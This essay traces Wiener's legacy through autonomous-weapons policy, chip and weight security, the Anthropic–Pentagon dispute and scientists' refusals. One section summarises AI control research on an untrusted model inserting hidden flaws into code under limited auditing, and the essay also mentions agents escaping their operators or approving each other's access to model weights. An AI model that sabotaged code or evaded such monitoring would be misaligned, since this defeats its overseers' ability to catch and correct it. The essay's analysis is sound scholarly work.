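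*Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (Technology and Society, 2017) connects his views with science and technology studies, a field that took shape in the 1970s and treats technology as something people can influence through politics. The article mostly shows that the field's scholars shared his concerns, not that they got them from him.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far AI safety has separated from AI ethics, which studies bias, accountability and other present harms. They examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups. Their figures for each group imply that about 47 percent of collaborations joined two safety researchers, 36 percent joined two ethics researchers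 and 17 percent crossed between the groups. If researchers had paired up regardless of subject, about half of collaborations would have crossed.

The two fields are divided, but not completely. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers and authors by keywords and found that about half the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. The study covers AI conferences, so it provides little evidence about labor economists, who mostly publish elsewhere.

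The two groups have reasons for staying apart. Some ethics researchers argue that attention to extinction draws money and talent away from people whom AI systems already harm. Some engineers answer that a demand for justice is too vague to build into a model. Even one writer can easily separate the two subjects, as Russell does in his 2022 essay. He lists surveillance, political manipulation, inequality, autonomous weapons and the loss of human roles in the economy, then leaves them to the volume's other contributors and turns to machines with the wrong objectives. Near the end he returns to some of them, warning that people might grow feeble as machines take over running civilization.

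Some recent work brings the subjects back together. Roytburg and Miller propose shared research programs and conferences, and the *International AI Safety Report* covers both labor markets and loss of control. Since 2025 several safety researchers have also argued that people could lose control gradually, without any machine seizing it. Employers and governments pay attention to ordinary people partly because they need their work, taxes and cooperation. If machines supplied most of the labor, people could lose much of their influence even if every machine did what its owner asked. On this view, the unemployment that Wiener described to Reuther in 1949 would itself help cause the loss of control.

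## What became of human control over command systems

In SAGE, an officer had to commit each weapon. Under positive control, a bomber crew turned back unless it received an explicit order to attack. Current American rules also hold people responsible for the use of force, but they allow a machine to choose individual targets after a person has switched it on.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

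The Department of Defense's rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). Both require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for missing a chance to remove the ambiguities of the 2012 text.

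American diplomats explained the phrase in a paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in August 2018. They wrote that the appropriate level of human judgment differs between weapons and situations, and that people need not control a weapon manually as long as they decide how, when, where and why to use it. Suppose a commander releases drones over a stretch of sea for two hours with instructions to attack one class of warship. He has judged the mission, the area and the type of target. Nobody has to look at a particular ship before a drone hits it, whereas in SAGE an officer made a new decision about each track.

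Just Security describes the three levels of autonomy in the Pentagon's directive on weapons. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the targets. An operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets while a person watches and can stop it, and a fully autonomous weapon does so without needing anyone to watch. The directive bans none of these. In 2023, Breaking Defense quoted an official who called the revision of the directive "not a major policy change".

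The directive is more specific about what operators must know. The controls must clearly show the system's status and which actions fall to the person and which to the system, and they must include procedures for switching functions on and off. Wiener had argued that an off switch is useless to someone who lacks timely information. A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more instructions. This rule resembles positive control, because the weapon stops when it has no valid permission, but here one permission can cover many attacks.

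Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before the services field them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, as long as they target objects such as missiles and not people.

The exemption covers the situation that defeated the automatic system at Illinois, in which many fast raids arrived at once. It is well justified, because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. But a supervisor also has the least time to notice a mistake under these conditions. On March 23, 2003, the computer of an American Patriot battery near the Iraqi border wrongly classified a returning British Tornado as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and, relying on this error, fired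 and killed both airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the crew's training had concentrated on recognizing threats and not on identifying false alarms.

Part of the directive comes from Cold War practice. The directive requires designers to follow Military Standard 882E, a method for finding and reducing hazards. The standard first appeared in 1969 and grew out of the Air Force's safety specifications for ballistic missiles in the early 1960s. The directive also distinguishes failures that lead to "unintended engagements" from interference by unauthorized people. Iklé drew a similar distinction for nuclear weapons in 1958, but the directive's may not come from his, since any safety engineer might draw it.

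The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 definition of an unintended engagement, which is force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The definition covers jamming and decoys, but not a machine that follows a badly chosen plan and hits only the targets in it. Wiener's war-winning machine could therefore cause a disaster without any unintended engagement.

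### Proposals in 2026

The 2023 directive was still the policy in the summer of 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Political pressure mostly favored using more AI. In June President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In the fall Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Guidance for setting it up followed two months later (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

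The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to turn the directive's principle into law. On June 10 it finished a draft of the annual defense bill that would require autonomous weapons to let humans supervise them and intervene or stop them, and to have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The weapons would also have to give operators adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets. The draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

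It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Like Sandia's list of nuclear accidents, this record would not show which activities were most dangerous unless it also included the hours and missions in which nothing went wrong. Funding is another weakness, because the Pentagon's operational test office would have to check the weapons under realistic conditions, but the year's budget request would cut its funds by two-thirds.

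Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate text was still the committee's version. The Senate committee's requirements were therefore still only proposals.

### Nuclear decisions and the talks with China

The committee's draft would prohibit autonomous systems and AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. A president could make the final decision while relying on software for the list of targets.

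A weaker provision, Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, is already law. It states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. "Positive" means the same here as in "positive control." The section is a statement of policy and sets no penalty.

In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes a White House statement that both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had until then resisted making such a declaration. The agreement did not arise from a fear that either country was about to hand control to a machine, according to The Star's *Biden,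 Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), so neither government gave up much by making it.

Trump and Xi discussed a broader principle in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in a television interview on November 20. He first said that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a person involved.

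A promise that a person will take part in every military decision would prevent a drone from choosing its own target. But if the promise covers only the launch of major operations, an officer can order an attack and leave thousands of smaller decisions to machines. Directive 3000.09 is compatible only with the narrower promise.

The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, by China's account of the talks, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported in November that Bessent's agreement on military decisions did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

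| Commitment | Form | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, revised 2023 | Written Pentagon policy | Senior officials can waive the review, and the department can change the policy |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | Written US law | States a policy without a penalty |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Written White House statement | Covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and has no inspections |
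| Senate committee text, June 2026 | Written draft | Not law |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Written statements by both governments | Does not define an incident |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Bessent's spoken account | No agreed text |

Even the written promises would be hard to verify. Schelling had pointed out that an inspector could see a radar but not the instructions given to its officers. Similarly, an inspector who saw a person at a console could not tell whether that person made the decisions or only confirmed the software's.

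### Locks on AI chips

Permissive action links let one person hold a weapon while somebody else controls its use. Several researchers want similar controls on the specialized chips that train AI. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Kulp and colleagues at RAND described chips that would stop working at full capacity when their license expired, until the owner renewed it.

Other proposals would make a chip prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends it a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most

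300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

away. A smuggler could delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer without extracting the key.

Kulp and colleagues were looking for an alternative to blanket export controls. Their paper and Iklé's memorandum both came from RAND, but that does not show that the idea passed from one to the other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, does compare controls on AI chips to controls on fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear bomb.

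Chip licensing resembles a weapon lock in one important respect, since a stolen chip without a license would be worth less to a thief. But American custodians guarded the locked warheads in Europe, while the buyer of an exported chip can take it apart in a private laboratory. A warhead also has no civilian use, so locking it disturbs nobody in peacetime, whereas a chip may serve hospitals and banks. The chip's calculations look much the same whether a customer is designing a medicine or a weapon. Finally, a model trained on licensed chips can later run on other chips.

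Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes remote shutdown. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that hackers and hostile governments could exploit the mechanism. Sandia's engineers had the same worry about coded controls on weapons. Chips are harder to protect because there are millions of them and many are connected to networks.

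### Two people and one set of weights

An AI model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. When Anthropic introduced stronger security for its models in May 2025, it required two people to authorize access to the weights. The company had recommended this practice in 2023, comparing it to a vault that needs two keyholders, an example from ordinary security rather than specifically from the nuclear two-person rule.

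Anthropic's rule, like the nuclear one, stops one person from acting alone but not two who cooperate. Stolen weights are harder to notice than a stolen warhead, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The developer may not know for months, and cannot get every copy back. The company also has to load the weights onto many servers to sell the model's services, whereas a warhead can stay in its bunker.

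Anthropic therefore combined the rule with limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At a billion bits a second, a thief could copy them in about 2.2 hours. At 10 million bits a second, the theft would take more than nine days. Commanders disliked weapon locks because they caused delay, but this delay is useful because it gives guards time to notice the theft.

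The two-person rule also assumes that the two people judge independently. AI agents now do much of the technical work in such companies. If one agent requests access and another copy of the same model approves it, a flaw in that model can affect both decisions, just as one failed relay cut several telephone lines to Colorado Springs in 1961.

### A channel for AI incidents

In May 2026, after talks in Beijing, the United States and China agreed to begin a dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed this in a briefing reported by The Standard. In September the two countries agreed on a communication channel for incidents. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security. Michael Kratsios, the White House science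 adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a sentence from each government about the channel. The two are almost identical, but the American one uses the administration's term "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The headline compares the channel to the nuclear hotline, but neither quoted sentence does.

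Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages passed between them. In a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, each side promised to notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. They also promised to report unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems if these could create such a risk. The agreement gave duty officers on both sides some idea of what to report.

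An AI channel could serve the same purpose if an agent escaped its operators and attacked foreign computers. The operators' government could use it to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. This would be harder to believe than a report of a nuclear accident, because a country that had ordered a cyberattack could give the same excuse. An innocent country might have to show the other side a secret model to prove its claim. A private company may also learn of the incident days before its government does.

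A telephone line between governments doesn't help if one side won't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. A useful agreement would specify which incidents each side must report, how soon, and which official has to respond.

### Deterrence before the event

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang borrow most openly from nuclear strategy in proposing deterrence between states. They expect a country to sabotage a rival's AI project that threatens to give the rival overwhelming power. The sabotage could escalate from covert interference and cyberattacks to attacks on data centers. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and compare it with mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. They also want governments to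 explain their "escalation ladder", an image Herman Kahn made famous.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence holds if each side can damage the other's project and knows that the other can do the same. Neither then has much to gain from a secret race. But unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, sabotage has to happen before the rival succeeds. It depends on intelligence about a machine that may not yet exist, which puts each country closer to the position of Schelling's frightened householder.

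Suppose, with invented numbers, that in any year a rival has a 2 percent chance of being close to a decisive breakthrough. Intelligence officers recognize 80 percent of such cases and raise a false alarm in 5 percent of ordinary years. The chance that an alarm is real is

(0.80 × 0.02) ÷ (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 25 percent

so three out of four acts of sabotage would hit a project that was not about to succeed. This might still be tolerable if the sabotage only delayed a training run. It would not be if the victim treated a strike on a data center as the start of a war.

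Wohlstetter had wanted weapons that could survive an attack, whereas deterrence by sabotage requires each side's AI projects to remain vulnerable. A country weakens this deterrence if it hides or disperses its computers. Copying a trained model makes dispersal easier, since the model can then survive the destruction of the building where it was trained. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), the RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubted that the comparison with mutual assured destruction was sound.

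Governments would have time to check a report and negotiate if progress took years. But if Good's intelligence explosion took only days, they would again be under pressure to act on a warning before confirming it, and perhaps to let software begin the sabotage.

### Measuring the supervisor

Nearly all these rules rely on a person noticing that something is wrong. After the 1950s, psychologists and engineers continued to study people in this role in cockpits, power stations and hospitals. They called the habit of accepting a machine's answer too readily "automation bias". Experiments in 2025 found that the problem persisted.

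In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the use of AI, into two groups. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. One group received correct advice, while the other received advice that the researchers had deliberately made wrong in three cases. The doctors with correct advice scored 84.9 percent on average and the others 73.3 percent, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

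If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. The doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, far longer than the Patriot crew had, so haste is not the obvious explanation. But no group worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors perform without AI after it has been introduced at their workplace. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers, from the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced a system that points out possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent afterward. The result is consistent with the warning that Fitts and his colleagues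 gave about pilots who always use the automatic pilot. However, the researchers did not assign doctors at random, and differences in patients or workload could explain part of the decline.

This tradition has reached the law through the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires developers of high-risk systems to help human supervisors stay aware of automation bias. The tradition has also reached defense policy through Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 at the Pentagon and co-wrote a 2024 study of the bias with Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or a machine. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much.

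AI safety researchers also test people and models together, but they have mostly asked whether a person can judge work too difficult for them to check alone. They have paid less attention to boredom, fatigue and lost skill. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt and colleagues tested ways to use a model that might be trying to insert hidden flaws into computer programs. They treated human attention as scarce and let people audit only a small share of the programs, which is close to the old question of load. But for simplicity, they assumed that auditors would always find the flaw in any flawed program they examined.

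Suppose an untrustworthy model keeps inserting flaws into programs until someone catches it, and people audit 80 percent of the flawed programs. If the auditors catch every flaw they examine, an average of 0.25 flaws (0.2 ÷ 0.8) get through before the model is caught. If tired auditors catch only 60 percent of the flaws they examine, the chance of catching each flaw falls to 48 percent, and the average rises to about 1.1 (0.52 ÷ 0.48), more than four times as many.

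## What became of refusal

Rules about human control apply to systems that somebody has already agreed to build. Wiener and the members of the Society for Social Responsibility in Science refused before that point, each deciding individually. Later scientists and engineers more often refused in groups, and in 2026 a chief executive refused on behalf of a company.

### A day without research

Late in 1968, several physics graduate students at MIT talked over dinner about what would happen if scientists refused to work until the Vietnam War was over. Murray Eden, a professor who helped plan what followed, describes the conversation in his introduction to *March 4* (Allen, 1970). The students decided to stop research for one day. They recruited professors partly because well-known names would bring publicity. Thomas Schelling and the physicist Hans Bethe were among those who spoke on March 3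 and 4, 1969.

Jerome Wiesner, by then MIT's provost, doubted that a single day would be very effective and recommended continuing work on arms control instead. Eden partly agreed, writing that a halt to all basic research might embarrass the government but would not affect the industries supplying the war, at least in the short run.

The students and professors also quarreled. Many professors feared for the university, while some students cared little about its stability. Twenty years earlier, Lee DuBridge had signed the advice never to build the hydrogen bomb. He was now President Nixon's new science adviser, and in January the students drafted an open letter criticizing his view that universities should in one way or another assist the Defense Department.

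The professors' group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, outlived the protest and later compiled a record of nuclear close calls. More demonstrations that year led MIT to give up the laboratory that designed missile guidance systems, though it kept Lincoln Laboratory. The guidance laboratory continued that work as an independent nonprofit.

Technology and Society draws a strong connection between Wiener and the Union of Concerned Scientists, but its main evidence is that MIT physicists founded the group. A better link is Jerome Lettvin, one of the professors the organizers recruited, who had belonged to Wiener's circle in the 1940s. Eden himself traced the idea to the war and the draft. As a precedent, he mentioned a comedy by Aristophanes in which the women of Athens force their men to make peace.

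### Parnas and the missile shield

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a system to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. David Parnas, a software engineer who had advised the Navy for years, joined a panel that paid $1,000 a day for advice on the computing the system would need. He resigned in June 1985 and explained why in eight short essays.

Parnas did not object to military work in general, but he argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the missile shield's software. It would have to recognize targets whose behavior its designers could not know in advance, while the enemy might be destroying the computers it ran on. Large programs usually become reliable only after people have used them and corrected the errors. SAGE's programmers learned this way at their first center, but a missile shield would first meet realistic conditions in a nuclear war, which would be over before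 anyone could fix a mistake.

In December, the rest of the panel replied that the software was feasible if designers divided the system into loosely connected parts. This would help keep one fault from spreading, but it would not allow a realistic test, so it did not answer Parnas's main point.

Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois circulated a pledge to take no money from the program, and several thousand scientists signed it. The government continued the research but never built the shield Reagan had described. High costs and the end of the Cold War may explain why, even if Parnas and the pledge had no effect.

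Wiener had refused because he expected the armed forces to use his work, while Parnas expected the product to fail. Officials can more easily accept Parnas's kind of argument because they need not share his morals, but it holds only while the technical problem remains. The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb had learned this in 1951, when a better design removed their practical objections.

### Google's staff and Project Maven

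In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone videos. Google was one of the contractors. In the spring of 2018, more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About 4,000 people eventually signed, and about a dozen employees resigned.

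In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms, but said it would still work with the military in other areas. The employees had won their first demand and part of the second.

The signers were fewer than 5 percent of the company's workforce, but they had disproportionate influence because Google was competing for a small supply of machine learning specialists and could not easily replace the ones it had. Unlike the members of Paschkis's society, Google's staff acted together and most of them stayed, so they sacrificed less, and their protest worried their employer more.

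The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles. In their letter, the employees had appealed to Google's reputation and its motto, "Don't Be Evil", not to Wiener, Parnas or the meetings at MIT.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began supplying American defense and intelligence agencies in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how a dispute arose between the two sides. Anthropic's terms for the military permitted offensive cyber operations and much intelligence work, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of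 blocking a use.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, that his concerns were understandable, then gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

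Amodei refused on February 26, and in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) he defended the two limits on different grounds. His case on weapons resembled Parnas's. He thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, but that current models were not reliable enough to control them. He opposed mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, even where the law permitted it. A better model would weaken his objection to autonomous weapons, because it would make fewer mistakes, but it would strengthen his objection to surveillance, because it would be better at assembling scattered records into a picture of someone's life.

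The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Hegseth formalized the designation on March 3 under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What it considered | Result |
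|---|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Designation under a 2018 supply-chain law | Refused to suspend it during the case |
| August 27 | Federal district court in California | Designation under an older procurement law, and the wider bans | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims |
| September 25 | Federal appeals court in Washington | Designation under the 2018 law | Ruled for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

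In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, which left only its distrust of the company. Lin doubted that this distrust was sincere, because on March 4, a day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

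The appeals court gave the Pentagon more latitude. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the judges stressed at the May hearing that AI models were unpredictable. Amodei had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. But unpredictability is a weak reason for excluding one company, since a rival's model would be unpredictable too. The majority's better argument was that judges have limited ability to decide whom the armed forces should trust during a conflict.

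The two rulings concerned different laws, so neither overturned the other. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

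Anthropic kept its limits but lost the Pentagon as a customer, and the Pentagon went on buying AI from other companies. The refusal also cost far more than Wiener's had. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. It had public support, including a legal brief from employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. In his statement, Amodei mentioned neither Google's staff nor any earlier scientist.

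### Who should set the limits?

Trump and Hegseth argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the country fights, and that Anthropic was trying to gain a veto over military operations. Wiener's critics could have said something similar in 1947, but he had withheld only his own help. Anthropic made a larger claim, since it was willing to sell but wanted to restrict what the buyer did afterward.

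Such a restriction could be dangerous in an emergency, because an officer facing an attack might not have time to ask a supplier for an exception. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to either limit. Lin, however, found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond the two limits. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and the company had offered to help it switch.

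Makers can answer that they learn about a machine's faults before anyone else. Amodei told Michael that Anthropic based its limits on what it knows about how its models behave and fail, not on doubts about the Pentagon's military expertise. This is a good reason for officials to listen to a maker's warnings, but less clearly a reason to let the maker decide, because the Pentagon also tests each model before using it and knows more about the conditions of combat.

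The argument from expertise also works better for weapons than for surveillance. Triclot distinguishes Wiener the inventor, who spoke about automatic factories, from Wiener the worried citizen, who spoke about the arms race, and the same distinction applies to AI companies. An AI company knows how often its model misidentifies a target, but it has no special authority on how much privacy Americans should have. It can still point out that a model makes legal kinds of surveillance much cheaper and more thorough than lawmakers expected.

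Amodei's point about the law is harder for the government to answer. A demand for "any lawful use" is reassuring only if the law already contains the right limits. American rules on human judgment in autonomous weapons are Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Congress could settle this by passing its own limits, and a company's refusal would then matter much less. Until it does, the government is free to look elsewhere when a supplier declines to sell for a particular purpose, and the case for also punishing that supplier is weak.

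### A letter from the people building it

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that the resulting systems could improve faster than people could learn to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

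Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signers of the letter on the first day, and the total later reached 1,171. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. Managers and employees were petitioning the government together, whereas at Google in 2018 employees had petitioned their managers.

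The signers did not refuse to do anything. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown either, only for the means to arrange one later. Their reason was that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone. Suppose that five companies could each build a dangerous system, and that each is 90 percent likely to hold back. The chance that all five do is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59 percent

which leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one goes ahead, even though each company is cautious. Fenwick had made a similar complaint about Wiener's refusal, that one man's conscience could not change a system that rewarded everyone else for carrying on.

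Competition is a less convincing excuse for doing nothing in the meantime, since the signers included people who run several of the leading competitors. John Schulman, who signed, made this point in a comment. He wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

The letter gave officials evidence that worry about the pace of AI was common inside the companies, including among their leaders. It was not binding, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were testing stronger, unreleased models that autumn. The statement itself does not mention any earlier protest. In the signers' comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI used Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" and compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom. Anca Dragan, who also signed, had co-written the Berkeley paper that opens with Wiener's warning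 about purposes, so at least one signer knew some of his work, but that paper does not discuss his refusal.

### Withholding what the machines found

Someone can also refuse to share knowledge while continuing the work that produced it. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

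Wiener had also withheld a piece of mathematics because of what others might do with it. But he kept it from a military contractor because he distrusted the armed forces, and the government already had its own copy. The two companies told the government first and kept their methods from the public. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how closely the companies worked with the administration. They timed their statements together to calm a week of rumors, although one of the companies was still fighting the Pentagon in court. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called such cooperation essential to national security.

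Wiener had said he would not accept a censorship in which he had no part. The companies had a part in this one, but other cryptographers did not, and those cryptographers could not check the findings or judge for themselves which systems needed replacing first. A reader who shared Wiener's distrust would also notice that the National Security Agency, which urged everyone to upgrade, breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. The agency might gain from knowing about a weakness while other countries still rely on the old systems.

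The companies had a better practical case for secrecy than Wiener did. A delay of a few months could not make a city safe from a missile, but even a short delay helps the owners of computer networks if they use it to replace their cryptography. Both companies planned to finish replacing their own by mid-2027.

It may well be short. Two companies had made such discoveries separately, so others could too. Suppose that five other groups each have a 5 percent chance of finding the same weaknesses in any month. The chance that at least one succeeds within six months is

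1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79 percent

The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument supports looking for weaknesses and replacing the old systems quickly, and it implies that nobody should rely on the methods staying secret.

Physicists at the start of the Second World War set a closer precedent than Wiener's letter. In 1939 Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make a powerful bomb, and in 1940 American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission so that Germany could not use them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on the subject, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to start a program. Similarly, every rival could learn from the companies' statement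 that the weaknesses existed and that an AI model could find them. The companies mentioned neither the physicists nor Wiener, and appealed instead to the cryptographers' custom of testing systems by trying to break them.

The physicists of 1940 could keep a method secret by not publishing it. An AI company that withholds a paper may still sell a model that can work out the same result for a customer who asks. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore also had to add safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.
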